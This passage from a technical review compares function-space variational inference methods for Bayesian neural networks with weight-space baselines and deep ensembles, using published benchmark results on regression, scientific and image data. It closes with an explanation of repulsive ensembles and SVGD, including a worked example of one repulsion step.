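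Cinquin and Bamler made a similar check with neural networks on five data sets of at most 1,599 examples. For each data set, they computed the exact GP posterior and measured the Wasserstein distance between samples from it and samples from each approximation with the same prior. On the Wine data the distance was 0.057 for GFSVI, 0.122 for fBNN and 0.017 for a sparse GP with 100 representative inputs. On Energy all three distances were near 0.004. The sparse GP was the most accurate overall, but GFSVI was at least as close as fBNN on every data set. This is direct evidence that GFSVI approximates its intended posterior better than fBNN does. The result does not apply to MFVI or FSVI, which have different priors and therefore different exact posteriors.

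The early evidence for fBNN itself is visual. Sun and colleagues sampled 20 noisy points from a sine wave, leaving a gap in the middle, and compared the network with the exact GP. With a periodic kernel, fBNN continued the wave beyond the data much as the GP did, but with slightly less uncertainty. MFVI could not fit the points, and with its KL term cut to a thousandth, it fitted them but did not continue the wave. A second test used a prior of random piecewise constant or piecewise linear functions. The fitted functions had roughly the right shape, but they did not cover the full range of functions that the data allowed. In both tests fBNN tended to produce too little variety, which is consistent with the linear benchmark.

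### Early results for fBNN

The regression results of Sun and colleagues date from 2019 and come from small networks, with one hidden layer of 50 neurons for the smaller data sets. They compared fBNN with MFVI and with Noisy K-FAC, a weight-space method that allows correlations between weights. The scores are average test log-likelihoods, the negative of NLL, so higher is better:

| Data set | MFVI | Noisy K-FAC | fBNN |
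|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −2.60 | −2.45 | −2.30 |
| Concrete | −3.15 | −3.04 | −3.10 |
| Energy | −1.50 | −1.42 | −0.68 |
| Wine | −0.98 | −0.97 | −1.04 |
| Yacht | −2.41 | −2.32 | −1.03 |

fBNN's large gains are on Energy and Yacht. Its typical error on Energy was 0.41, compared with 0.57 for MFVI. A Gaussian forecast with a constant spread that matched those errors would score about −0.53 and −0.85. fBNN came within 0.15 of its figure, while MFVI fell 0.65 short. More than half of the gain on Energy therefore came from a better estimate of the spread and the rest from better point predictions. On Wine both methods were close to the best score for their errors, and fBNN lost because its predictions were slightly worse.

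On five larger data sets, with up to 241,600 examples, the differences were smaller. fBNN had the higher log-likelihood on Naval and GPU, tied on Protein, and had the lower log-likelihood on both video transcoding sets despite a lower average error. These tables also omit the GP that supplied the prior, so we can't tell from them how much the network added to it.

The comparison with the GP is available for contextual bandits. In these problems an agent sees some features, picks an action and learns only the reward of that action, so it has to try uncertain actions now and then. The agent here used Thompson sampling, which draws one function from the posterior and takes the action that looks best under it. The score is regret, the reward lost by not taking the best action, as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random. Averaged over the tasks, it was:

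| Method | Mean regret (%) |
|---|---|
| fBNN, three hidden layers of 500 neurons | 40.9 |
| fBNN, one hidden layer of 500 neurons | 41.3 |
| fBNN, one hidden layer of 50 neurons | 41.9 |
| The GP used as fBNN's prior | 41.7 |
| Dropout | 41.7 |
| Networks trained on resampled data | 42.6 |
| MFVI, one hidden layer of 50 neurons | 52.7 |
| MFVI, one hidden layer of 500 neurons | 66.2 |

fBNN beat MFVI by a wide margin, but it had no such lead over the GP or over dropout, which switches off random neurons and needs no prior over functions. Sun and colleagues' description of fBNN as winning by a wide margin is therefore too broad. The networks trained on resampled data, the nearest thing to a deep ensemble in these tests, were also close behind. The effect of width is more informative. MFVI got much worse when the layer grew from 50 to 500 neurons, as the analysis of redundant weights predicts,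 but fBNN did not.

### Eleven regression data sets

Cinquin and Bamler ran a broader comparison on eleven UCI data sets of 308 to 434,874 examples, with five-fold cross-validation. Every network had the same architecture and independent Gaussian weights. GFSVI and FSVI used 500 context points spread uniformly over the input region, while fBNN used 50 such points and 450 training inputs. The comparison also included variational implicit processes (VIP), which take a BNN as the prior and approximate its posterior with a GP.

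For OOD detection, they mixed each test set with an equal number of records from an unrelated collection of songs, cut down to the same number of features. They then looked for the single threshold on the predictive variance that best separated the two groups. The score is the accuracy of that threshold, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows each method's mean rank over the eleven data sets, where 1 is best:

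| Method | Test log-likelihood | Squared error | OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFSVI | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| fBNN | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| VIP | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Linearised Laplace | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| FSVI | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| MFVI | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

GFSVI leads in all three columns, but the ranks don't show how large the differences are. Methods whose error bars overlap with the best one's share first place, and the same rule then applies to the rest, so a noisy method can rank well. On Yacht, fBNN scored 0.55 with a standard error of 0.74 and shared first place with GFSVI, which scored 1.06 with a standard error of 0.08.

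MFVI ranks low as much because it fits the data poorly as because its uncertainty estimates are poor. The targets have a variance of 1, so always predicting the average gives a squared error of about 1. MFVI's error was 0.68 on Yacht and 0.70 on Concrete, compared with 0.003 and 0.11 for GFSVI. Its log-likelihood on Yacht was 2.7 lower, so GFSVI typically gave the true values about 15 times as much probability density. MFVI had barely learned these two tasks, which makes it an easy baseline to beat. FSVI also fit some datasets poorly, with a squared error of 1.0 on Boston and 1.3 on Wine, no better than predicting the average. Cinquin and Bamler wrote their own version of FSVI from its published description, so these numbers may understate its performance.

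GFSVI was not the best method on every dataset. On Wave, which has 288,000 examples, MFVI had the best log-likelihood, 6.9 against 5.5 for GFSVI. FSVI and VIP beat GFSVI on Protein. In OOD detection on Denmark, the largest dataset, GFSVI scored 0.52, hardly better than guessing, while fBNN reached 0.61.

FSVI ranked second in OOD detection even though it has no GP prior, ahead of fBNN, which has one. This is probably because 450 of fBNN's 500 context points were training inputs, which left few points to make the network uncertain elsewhere, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

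Cinquin and colleagues later used the same eleven data sets to test FSP-Laplace, the Laplace approximation with a GP prior. A single network with a learned noise level and no distribution over its weights did best on test log-likelihood, with a mean rank of 1.4. FSP-Laplace and fBNN each had a mean rank of 1.6, and the linearised Laplace approximation with an ordinary weight prior had 2.7. The test examples come from the same source as the training examples, so there is little epistemic uncertainty to represent, and a good estimate of the noise is enough to score well. Test log-likelihood on such data is therefore a poor measure of how well a BNN represents epistemic uncertainty.

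The other change is in OOD detection. The ordinary Laplace approximation tied with MFVI for second-to-last place in the earlier study, but in the later one its mean rank was 1.7, slightly ahead of FSP-Laplace at 1.8 and well ahead of fBNN at 3.1. Its accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.91 on Boston and from 0.63 to 0.99 on Protein. The most plausible explanation is that the earlier study gave every network independent Gaussian weights, while the later one used the full curvature matrix, which includes correlations between weights. Other settings changed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of these correlations. But it suggests that a weight-space method with correlations can match function-space methods at detecting unfamiliar tabular data, and that part of GFSVI's lead came from weak baselines.

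Neither study includes deep ensembles, the strongest common alternative. Their results support the claim that function-space inference beats MFVI on tabular data, but leave open whether it beats deep ensembles.

### Scientific data with a known structure

A prior over functions should help most when someone knows the structure of the problem. Ocean currents are a good test, because a standard result in fluid dynamics, the Helmholtz decomposition, splits any flow into a part that spreads out and a part that rotates. Both research teams built this split into the kernel and the networks. The models saw 20 velocity measurements from buoys in the Gulf of Mexico and had to predict the currents elsewhere. The GP had the same scores in both studies, so the results are comparable, although the networks in the second study were twice as wide:

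| Method | Test log-likelihood | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| FSP-Laplace | 0.28 | 0.017 |
| GP | −0.51 | 0.013 |
| GFSVI | −6.6 | 0.021 |
| VIP | −11.6 | 0.026 |
| FSVI | −22.7 | 0.034 |
| fBNN | −35.3 | 0.018 |
| Linearised Laplace | −126,845 | 0.032 |

The errors differ by less than a factor of three but the log-likelihoods differ enormously, which is a sign of overconfidence. A forecast that misses by 0.15 has a log-likelihood of 0.5 if its stated standard deviation is also 0.15, but −9.9 if the stated value is 0.03. Cinquin and colleagues confirm that fBNN strongly underestimated the variance on this problem. The GP prior made GFSVI much better than FSVI, whose prior comes from the weights, but the plain GP still beat GFSVI on both measures. Cinquin and Bamler conclude that the kernel describes the currents so well that the network's own tendencies make the predictions worse. FSP-Laplace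 is the only network that beat the GP on log-likelihood, and its squared error was still higher than the GP's.

The record of atmospheric carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii gave the opposite pattern. Cinquin and colleagues trained on the first 70% of the monthly measurements since 1974 and forecast the remaining 30%. They used a textbook kernel designed for this series and gave the networks a sine and a cosine of the date as extra inputs. FSP-Laplace had the lowest squared error, at 8.9, compared with 28.3 for the ordinary Laplace approximation, 35.7 for the GP and 38.4 for fBNN. But its log-likelihood was worse than the GP's (−6,015 compared with −2,124). All the networks underestimated the noise, which made the error bars on FSP-Laplace's forecast misleading.

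Cinquin and colleagues also tried FSP-Laplace in Bayesian optimisation, the search for the highest point of an unknown function using few evaluations. A model predicts the function, and its uncertainty determines where to evaluate next, so poor uncertainty estimates waste evaluations. On problems with few inputs, FSP-Laplace found better values than the ordinary Laplace approximation, and found them sooner. It did about as well as the GP, and clearly better on one task based on a differential equation. With more inputs, the three methods did about equally well. Sun and colleagues had found fBNN comparable to or better than a standard approximation of a GP, but they drew their target functions from GPs, which suits a GP prior.

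Overconfidence also matters in simulation-based inference, where scientists estimate the unknown parameters of a simulator, for example in cosmology or epidemiology. The simulator can generate data, but its likelihood can't be computed, so a neural network learns from simulated examples which parameters fit an observation. In *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, Delaunoy (2024) argues that too little uncertainty is worse than too much, because it can lead scientists to reject a correct theory, while too much only delays the rejection of a wrong one. Delaunoy designs a prior over functions and converts it into a prior over weights. The resulting BNNs were less overconfident than similar methods without BNNs, even with few simulations, which is useful when each simulation takes a lot of computation. Because the inference itself can stay in weight space, this result supports designing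 priors with functions in mind but doesn't test whether the KL divergence should compare functions.

### When a plain Gaussian process is the better choice

With up to a few thousand examples and a kernel that suits the problem, exact GP inference is usually the sensible first choice. It has no approximation error in regression with Gaussian noise, and GFSVI and fBNN in effect approximate it. Cinquin and Bamler could run it on the five data sets with fewer than 2,000 examples, where it detected the song records better than GFSVI on four and equally well on the fifth. On Concrete, detection accuracy was 0.93 for the GP and 0.66 for GFSVI. Sparse GPs, which scale to larger data sets, scored higher than GFSVI on nine of the eleven sets, although the difference on Energy was negligible.

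The GP looks worse on test log-likelihood in that study, scoring −0.9 on Yacht compared with 1.1 for GFSVI. In the later study by Cinquin and colleagues, the GP scored 1.3 on Yacht and the sparse GP 1.5, while FSP-Laplace scored 0.2. The two studies chose the kernel parameters differently, and a GP with badly chosen parameters is a weak baseline. Papers reporting that a network beats a GP should therefore show that the GP was properly tuned.

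A network has the advantage over a GP when no simple kernel suits the data or the data set is large. On Wave, which has 49 features, GFSVI's detection accuracy was 0.98 and the sparse GP's was 0.51. Common kernels measure similarity by the distance between inputs, and with many features most inputs are about equally far apart. Cinquin and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to find a good GP prior for high-dimensional inputs such as images.

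## How does it compare on image classification?

Image classifiers have no exact posterior to compare with, so the evidence is their accuracy, calibration and OOD detection scores. A fair comparison must exclude runs that took their context points from another dataset of real images. With synthetic context points, such as plain colours or noise, FSVI clearly beat MFVI on CIFAR-10, but it detected unfamiliar images no better than a single ordinary network and did worse than a deep ensemble. Its lead on the simpler FashionMNIST data was much larger, but a later rerun did not reproduce it.

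### FSVI on CIFAR-10

Rudner and colleagues compared methods on ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11 million weights, using ten random seeds. They tested OOD detection on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. FSVI's context points were a mix of single-colour images and training images. The stated shares add up to 150%, so the exact mix is unclear.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC against SVHN (%) |
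|---|---|---|---|
| MFVI | 89.98 | 0.040 | 92.14 |
| Single ordinary network | 93.19 | 0.043 | 94.65 |
| FSVI | 93.35 | 0.034 | 94.76 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.13 | 0.019 | 98.04 |
| Ensemble of FSVI networks | 95.19 | 0.013 | 99.19 |

FSVI made a third fewer classification errors than MFVI and misranked a third fewer pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images. But MFVI did worse than the ordinary network on both measures, so it is a weak baseline. FSVI's lead over the ordinary network in detecting unfamiliar images is 0.11 points, less than the standard error of either score (0.24 and 0.27). Its ECE is about a fifth lower than the ordinary network's, a real but small gain. Temperature scaling the ordinary network might have closed that gap, but the comparison doesn't include a temperature-scaled network.

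With synthetic inputs, FSVI was the only method training a single network that detected SVHN no worse than the ordinary network. Dropout, SWAG and MFVI all did worse, with AUROCs between 89.8 and 92.4. So did deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which has no distribution over weights but measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of each class. DUQ scored 92.7, although its accuracy of 94.10% was higher than FSVI's.

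The deep ensemble was better than FSVI by a wide margin on all three scores. FSVI put 5.2% of the pairs in the wrong order, compared with 2.0% for the ensemble. Averaging several networks trained with FSVI reduced this to 0.8%. This FSVI ensemble matched the deep ensemble's accuracy within the error and had a lower ECE, so FSVI and ensembling seem to provide different benefits. Comparing the two ensembles is fairer than comparing the deep ensemble with a single FSVI network, because an FSVI ensemble takes at least as much computation as an ordinary one. The evidence for a gain in detection is moderate, since the FSVI ensemble's AUROC has a standard error of 0.41.

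### A larger gain on FashionMNIST

For FashionMNIST, Rudner and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, and two fully connected ones. FSVI's context points were again a mixture of plain images and training images. They tested detection on MNIST (handwritten digits) and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces):

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC, MNIST (%) | AUROC, notMNIST (%) |
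|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 91.73 | 0.037 | 87.00 | 74.85 |
| MFVI | 91.03 | 0.038 | 93.10 | 88.88 |
| MFVI, KL term cut to a tenth | 91.38 | 0.058 | 86.30 | 80.78 |
| Laplace | 92.25 | 0.012 | 95.55 | not reported |
| DUQ | 92.40 | not reported | 95.50 | 94.60 |
| FSVI | 93.13 | 0.012 | 96.23 | 95.02 |
| Deep ensemble | 92.49 | 0.019 | 89.22 | 83.17 |
| Ensemble of FSVI networks | 94.44 | 0.020 | 97.85 | 96.95 |

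A single FSVI network beat a deep ensemble on every score. It put 3.8% of the MNIST pairs in the wrong order, compared with 10.8% for the ensemble and 13.0% for the ordinary network. The gap was wider on notMNIST.

Other methods achieved much of this gain without function-space inference. MFVI closed about two thirds of the gap between the ordinary network and FSVI on MNIST. The Laplace approximation, a weight-space method, had the same ECE as FSVI, and its AUROC was only 0.7 points lower, less than the combined standard error. DUQ, which is not Bayesian, was also within the error of FSVI on both detection tests. The missing entries in the Laplace and DUQ rows suggest that Rudner and colleagues copied some of these numbers from earlier papers, in which case the training conditions may have differed.

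Ensembling improved FSVI's accuracy and detection on FashionMNIST but raised its ECE from 0.012 to 0.020. The ECE probably rose because averaging several networks spreads the probability over more classes, which helps overconfident networks but can make well-calibrated ones underconfident.

### Why the two data sets may differ

Rudner and colleagues ran no experiment that isolates the reason for the difference, so any explanation has to be inferred from the scores. The simplest is that CIFAR-10 left less room for improvement, since the ordinary network already had an AUROC of 94.65. This can't be the whole explanation, because the deep ensemble scored 3.4 points higher.

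The context images may also have suited one task better than the other. FashionMNIST and MNIST both show greyscale shapes on a black background, and a digit is only a few thin strokes, so a network that has learned to be uncertain about plain images may be uncertain about digits too. SVHN photographs don't resemble plain images, because they have colour gradients, shadows and texture. The CIFAR-10 run that used real photographs as context points fits this explanation, since it reached the deep ensemble's AUROC.

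The networks also differed. MFVI improved detection on the small FashionMNIST network but made it worse on ResNet-18, which suggests that independent Gaussians over the weights work poorly in the larger network. FSVI also uses independent Gaussians, which may have limited it on CIFAR-10.

The strength of the prior seems to matter more on FashionMNIST than on CIFAR-10. Cutting the KL term of MFVI to a tenth lowered its AUROC on MNIST by 6.8 points, to slightly below that of the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the same cut changed the AUROC by only 0.3 points, well within the error. With mini-batches of 128 images, FSVI's published objective weights the KL term more than 400 times as heavily as the ELBO would. Some of FSVI's lead on FashionMNIST could therefore come from a stronger pull towards an uncertain prior rather than from working in function space. Running MFVI with a heavier KL term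 would help to settle this.

### GP priors on images

Cinquin and Bamler tested GFSVI, their method with a GP prior, on MNIST and FashionMNIST. They chose the kernel's parameters by fitting the GP to the training labels, which they first converted into regression targets. Each training step used 25 context points, about half of them training images and half random noise, with every pixel drawn from a range wider than that of the real images. The table gives the log-likelihood (higher is better), ECE and OOD detection accuracy. Detection accuracy is the same one-threshold score as in their tabular tests, but applied to predictive entropy, with each data set serving as the unfamiliar one for the other:

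| Method | MNIST log-lik. | MNIST ECE | MNIST detection | Fashion log-lik. | Fashion ECE | Fashion detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFSVI | −0.033 | 0.002 | 0.921 | −0.260 | 0.020 | 0.853 |
| fBNN | −0.145 | 0.064 | 0.894 | −0.300 | 0.027 | 0.925 |
| FSVI | −0.047 | 0.007 | 0.887 | −0.261 | 0.022 | 0.802 |
| MFVI | −0.078 | 0.021 | 0.928 | −0.290 | 0.010 | 0.805 |
| VIP | −0.033 | 0.002 | 0.871 | −0.252 | 0.024 | 0.790 |
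| Laplace | −0.108 | 0.048 | 0.903 | −0.426 | 0.060 | 0.826 |

GFSVI had a slightly better log-likelihood than MFVI on both data sets. On FashionMNIST, it typically gave the correct label about 3% more probability, but MFVI had half the ECE (0.010 against 0.020) and slightly higher accuracy (91.3% against 91.0%). On MNIST, the two detected unfamiliar images equally well within the error. With synthetic context points, GFSVI's clearest advantage over MFVI was in detecting unfamiliar images on FashionMNIST (0.853 against 0.805).

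The paper's log-likelihood score penalises epistemic uncertainty because it averages the log-probability over sampled networks instead of taking the log of their averaged prediction. If one sampled network gives the correct label a probability of 90% and another gives it 50%, the score is −0.40, whereas their averaged prediction of 70% would score −0.36.

No function-space method was best on every measure. fBNN was the best at detecting out-of-distribution inputs on FashionMNIST, with a score of 0.925, but on MNIST it made three times as many classification errors as GFSVI and had an ECE of 0.064. VIP matched or beat GFSVI on log-likelihood but was the worst at detecting out-of-distribution inputs on both data sets.

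The kind of noise mattered about as much as the method. Cinquin and Bamler also tried context images in which each pixel was copied from the same position in a randomly chosen training image. With these, GFSVI's detection accuracy on MNIST fell from 0.921 to 0.868, so it went from tying with MFVI to clearly trailing it. fBNN's detection accuracy on FashionMNIST fell from 0.925 to 0.842, while its ECE on MNIST improved from 0.064 to 0.003. Neither kind of noise uses outside data, so the ranking of function-space methods on images can change with the choice of noise alone, which is a detail of the set-up unrelated to inference.

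### FSVI's scores did not carry over

Both studies ran FSVI and MFVI on FashionMNIST with synthetic context points, so their results can be compared directly, at least in part:

| | Rudner and colleagues | Cinquin and Bamler |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Two convolutional layers | Three convolutional layers |
| Synthetic context images | Plain single shades | Random noise |
| Training | 30 passes, fixed schedule | Stopped when validation loss stopped falling |
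| Random seeds | Ten | Five |
| Detection score | AUROC | Accuracy of the best threshold |
| FSVI accuracy | 93.1% | 90.9% |
| MFVI accuracy | 91.0% | 91.3% |
| FSVI ECE | 0.012 | 0.022 |
| MFVI ECE | 0.038 | 0.010 |
| FSVI detection of MNIST | 0.962 | 0.802 |
| MFVI detection of MNIST | 0.931 | 0.805 |

The two detection scores, AUROC and threshold accuracy, are on different scales. If the entropies of both groups of images were Gaussian with equal width, and the groups were the same size, AUROCs of 0.962 and 0.931 would correspond to threshold accuracies of about 0.90 and 0.85. Real entropies are not Gaussian, so the conversion is rough, but it suggests that both methods did worse in the rerun and that FSVI's performance dropped more. In any case, the change of metric cannot explain why FSVI's lead over MFVI disappeared.

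It also cannot explain the accuracies. MFVI classified about equally well in both studies, so the networks were probably of similar quality, but FSVI went from two points ahead of MFVI to slightly behind. One possible cause is that Cinquin and Bamler used their own version of FSVI, as in the regression tests. Another is that they used different context images. They attribute their pixel-copying scheme to Rudner and colleagues, but it fills an image with unrelated pixel values, whereas the original fills it with a single value. The rerun therefore included none of the plain images used in the original FSVI paper.

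The calibration scores are more puzzling, because MFVI's ECE was almost four times as high in the first study as in the second. Early stopping is a plausible reason, since networks tend to become overconfident when training continues after the validation loss stops falling. If so, training length affected MFVI's calibration more than the choice between weight space and function space did.

FSVI's large lead on FashionMNIST is therefore unconfirmed. The rerun may have put FSVI at a disadvantage, but someone who implements the method from its paper may not get the published gain. Cinquin and Bamler did not repeat the CIFAR-10 experiment, so their study neither confirms nor contradicts FSVI's advantage over MFVI there.

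### Comparisons from 2026

*Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes* reports newer image experiments, which include fBNN, VIP and two other function-space methods that use a small set of representative inputs. These two are sparse implicit processes (SIP) and the paper's own method, GMVIP, which draws a function from a BNN prior and corrects its values at those inputs to fit the data. The experiments use LeNet, a small and old convolutional network, with ordinary convolutional layers and a distribution over the weights of only the last three layers.

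fBNN took its prior from a BNN here instead of a GP. It and MFVI therefore appear to have had similar priors and to have differed mainly in the inference, which is rare in this literature. On FashionMNIST, fBNN tied with GMVIP for the best NLL, while GMVIP had the fewest errors. On CIFAR-10, SIP had the best NLL and accuracy. MFVI had the lowest ECE, though often with worse accuracy and NLL. This is the same pattern as in Cinquin and Bamler's FashionMNIST results, where function-space methods gave the correct label more probability overall and MFVI stated its confidence more accurately.

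In a second experiment, the same study trained only a linear classifier on fixed image features from CLIP, a large pretrained model, and applied temperature scaling to every method. On CIFAR-10 the two most accurate methods, GMVIP and VIP, reached 94.45% and 94.42%, a difference of three images in 10,000, with NLLs of 0.167 and 0.170. SIP had the lowest ECE, 0.0057, and GMVIP's was 0.0058. With pretrained features and temperature scaling, the choice among these function-space methods made little difference. The experiments do not include a deep ensemble or an OOD detection test on images, so they do not test the main CIFAR-10 result of Rudner and colleagues.

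Weight-space baselines have also improved. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) trains small Bayesian classifiers on the fixed features of a Wide ResNet-28-10, a larger image network, and compares them with a deep ensemble. The ensemble reached 96.06% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ECE of 0.032. On CIFAR-100, ECE was 0.084 for the ensemble, 0.048 for MFVI trained with Bayes by Backprop, and 0.031 for the paper's own weight-space method. MFVI's poor results on CIFAR-10 in the FSVI paper may therefore be due in large part to the difficulty of training a whole ResNet-18 with it. On fixed features, MFVI can be better calibrated than a deep ensemble, which makes it a much stronger baseline for function-space methods.

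## Does making ensemble members disagree improve deep ensembles?

The members of a deep ensemble train independently, so any disagreement between them comes from their random starting weights and the random order of the data. The resulting ensembles have been hard to beat. On CIFAR-10, one was far better than a single FSVI network at detecting images of house numbers as unfamiliar. Several methods add a term that pushes the members apart, in their weights or in their outputs. On small regression problems, pushing the outputs apart brings an ensemble much closer to the true posterior. On image classifiers the gains are small, and on CIFAR-10 some results are worse than an ordinary ensemble's.

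### What an ordinary ensemble leaves out

If training penalizes large weights, the ensemble is a set of MAP networks, so it is a rough Bayesian average over a few points. But nothing makes these points spread as widely as the posterior does.

*Calibrating Deep Ensemble through Functional Variational Inference* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows the extreme case of agreement between members, using a network with no hidden layers. Its loss has a single minimum, so all 50 members ended up as the same function. In the one-weight model that illustrated the Laplace approximation, the exact posterior variance at $x = 3$ was 0.82, but an ensemble of any size gives a variance of zero.

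Networks with hidden layers have many minima, which brings some variety back. But Deng and colleagues found that the ensemble's uncertainty got worse as they made the network larger. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, suggest that this is because training in larger networks depends less on the starting point. They cite a result that the error of an ensemble approaches that of a single network as the number of weights goes to infinity. Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024), in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, point to contrary evidence that random starts are enough to keep members in different minima when the ensemble is small and the loss has many minima. Networks at different minima can still compute similar functions, though.

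Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD) shows more exactly what is missing. It is an inference method that moves a set of $n$ networks together, so that the set comes to represent the posterior. Papers on such methods call the networks particles. Each step moves network $i$ in the direction

$$\phi(w_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[k(w_j, w_i)\,\nabla_{w_j} \log p(w_j \mid D) + \nabla_{w_j} k(w_j, w_i)\Big].$$

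The kernel $k$ is large for similar networks and small for different ones. The first term moves network $i$ towards higher log-posterior, using an average of all the networks' gradients that gives more weight to similar networks. The second term pushes it away from similar networks. *On Stein Variational Neural Network Ensembles* (D'Angelo, Fortuin and Wenzel, 2021) sets the kernel to $n$ when the two networks are identical and to zero otherwise. The second term then vanishes, each network follows only its own gradient, and the result is an ordinary deep ensemble. Adding random noise of the right size to each step of this ensemble gives a known sampling method that converges to the posterior. An ordinary ensemble therefore lacks the two parts of a posterior sampler, repulsion and noise, that would make its spread correct.

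### Changing the error signal at the output

To push apart outputs instead of weights, Wang and colleagues apply SVGD to the function values, in a method known as f-SVGD. Let $f_i$ be the list of outputs of member $i$ at a set of context points, and $J_i$ the Jacobian of those outputs with respect to its weights. The update is

$$\Delta w_i \propto J_i^\top \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[k(f_j, f_i)\,\nabla_{f_j} \log p(f_j \mid D) + \nabla_{f_j} k(f_j, f_i)\Big].$$

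Ordinary backpropagation has the same form. It computes an error signal at the output and multiplies it by $J_i^\top$ to get the change in the weights. For regression, the error signal is the difference between label and prediction, divided by the noise variance. Wang and colleagues replace this signal with one that combines the errors of all the members with a term that pushes their predictions apart. The rest of the training code stays the same.

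The context points are a mini-batch of training inputs plus random inputs near the training data. To estimate the gradient of the prior, the algorithm draws networks from the weight prior and fits a Gaussian to their outputs at a few inputs. Wang and colleagues tested most of these shortcuts on a problem with only 24 possible inputs, where they could also update the function values directly. With 1,000 members, representing functions by networks and sampling the context points added little error beyond that from using a finite number of members.

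The comparison with HMC used 20 noisy data points in two clusters and ensembles of 50 members. Function-space SVGD roughly matched HMC's uncertainty, while weight-space SVGD severely underestimated it. Widening the layers from 5 to 100 neurons made the weight-space members collapse onto a single function, but the function-space result stayed stable. On the standard regression data sets, function-space SVGD also had lower test NLL than weight-space SVGD, for example 2.84 against 3.08 on Concrete and 2.80 against 2.95 on Protein. These regression comparisons show that repulsion works better between functions than between weights, but they don't include an ordinary deep ensemble, so they don't show whether adding repulsion improves on one.

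Two contextual bandit problems provide a closer comparison, because one baseline, a set of 20 networks trained on resampled data, resembles a deep ensemble. On the wheel problem, one action always gives a moderate reward, but in about a tenth of situations another action gives a much larger one. An overconfident agent settles on the safe action and never discovers the better one. The regret was 7.5 for f-SVGD and 42.2 for the resampled networks. On the mushroom problem, where the agent decides which mushrooms to eat, the resampled networks did better, with a regret of 2.7 against 4.4. Repulsion therefore helped on the wheel problem, where finding the best action requires deliberate exploration.

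### Inputs altered by an attacker

Wang and colleagues also tested adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker changes slightly to cause a wrong answer. The attacker knew the whole model and used its gradients. On handwritten digits, the attack pushed each image towards the class "0" in many steps, each changing a pixel by at most a hundredth of its range. An f-SVGD ensemble of 20 networks kept more of its accuracy than weight-space SVGD or dropout did. On CIFAR-10, f-SVGD with eight ResNet-32 networks withstood a one-step attack better than an ordinary ensemble of eight.

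A plausible reason is that an alteration that fools one member is less likely to fool the others if they rely on different features. However, the CIFAR-10 result is only modest evidence of robustness, because one-step attacks are weak and many defences that stop them fail against attacks with more steps.

On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, repulsion made the ensemble slightly worse. Its accuracy was 93.4%, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary ensemble and 92.5% for a single network. Its NLL was 0.218, compared with 0.203 for the ordinary ensemble. Wang and colleagues note that defenses against attacks often lose some accuracy on unaltered images.

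### Repulsion as a flow towards the posterior

D'Angelo and Fortuin object to a feature of SVGD, the averaging of gradients across members. With many dimensions, a kernel is a poor guide to which members are similar, so a member may follow gradients that have little to do with it. In f-SVGD, the gradients of other members also pass through member $i$'s own Jacobian, although two functions that look alike on one batch may differ elsewhere. Their repulsive ensemble lets each member follow its own gradient, as in ordinary training, and adds only the push:

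$$\phi(w_i) = \nabla_{w_i} \log p(w_i \mid D) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{w_i} k(w_i, w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i, w_j)}, \qquad k(w_i, w_j) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|w_i - w_j\|^2}{h}\Big).$$

The number $h$ sets the distance over which members affect each other. The algorithm recomputes $h$ during training from the median distance between members, so the repulsion between them does not vanish as they move apart.

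This particular push comes from a general result about probability distributions. Suppose a cloud of points has density $\rho$ and the target is the posterior $\pi$. The KL divergence between them falls fastest, in a sense that the Wasserstein distance makes precise, if every point moves with velocity

$$\nabla \log \pi - \nabla \log \rho.$$

The first term moves points to where the posterior is high, and the second moves them away from where the cloud is already dense. When the cloud matches the posterior, the two terms cancel and the cloud stops changing. The path the cloud follows is a gradient flow. An ensemble has only a few members, so the algorithm estimates the density by placing a small bump (the kernel) at each member. The gradient of the log of this estimate is the repulsive term above.

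D'Angelo and Fortuin conclude that repulsion between members turns ensemble training into proper Bayesian inference. This is guaranteed only in the limit of infinitely many members, with a kernel width that shrinks as their number grows. Their experiments used 20 to 100 members, so the guarantee does not cover the ensembles they tested.

The function-space version applies the same update to the outputs $f_i$ on a batch of training inputs and converts the result into a change of weights:

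$$\phi(w_i) = J_i^\top\Big[\nabla_{f_i} \log p(f_i \mid D) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{f_i} k(f_i, f_j)}{\sum_j k(f_i, f_j)}\Big].$$

Multiplying by $J_i^\top$ projects the desired change in outputs onto changes the weights can produce. The projection also alters the path the functions follow, and D'Angelo and Fortuin leave its effect on their convergence argument to future work.

### One repulsion step by hand

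For example, two members of the form $f(x) = wx$, with weights 0.4 and 0.6, output 0.8 and 1.2 on a single training input $x = 2$ with label 1. The noise variance is 0.25, the prior is flat and $h = 0.16$. The squared distance between the outputs is 0.16, so the kernel value is $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$.

The label pulls member 1 upwards with strength $(1 - 0.8)/0.25 = 0.8$. The other member pushes it downwards with strength

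$$\frac{(2/0.16) \times 0.4 \times 0.37}{1 + 0.37} \approx 1.34.$$

The net signal is $-0.54$. The Jacobian is $x = 2$, so the signal for the weight is $-1.09$, and a step of size 0.01 moves the weight from 0.400 to 0.389. By symmetry, the other weight moves from 0.600 to 0.611. The outputs are now 0.78 and 1.22, further apart than before. In an ordinary ensemble, only the label affects the update, so a step of the same size gives outputs of 0.83 and 1.17, and both members eventually predict exactly 1.

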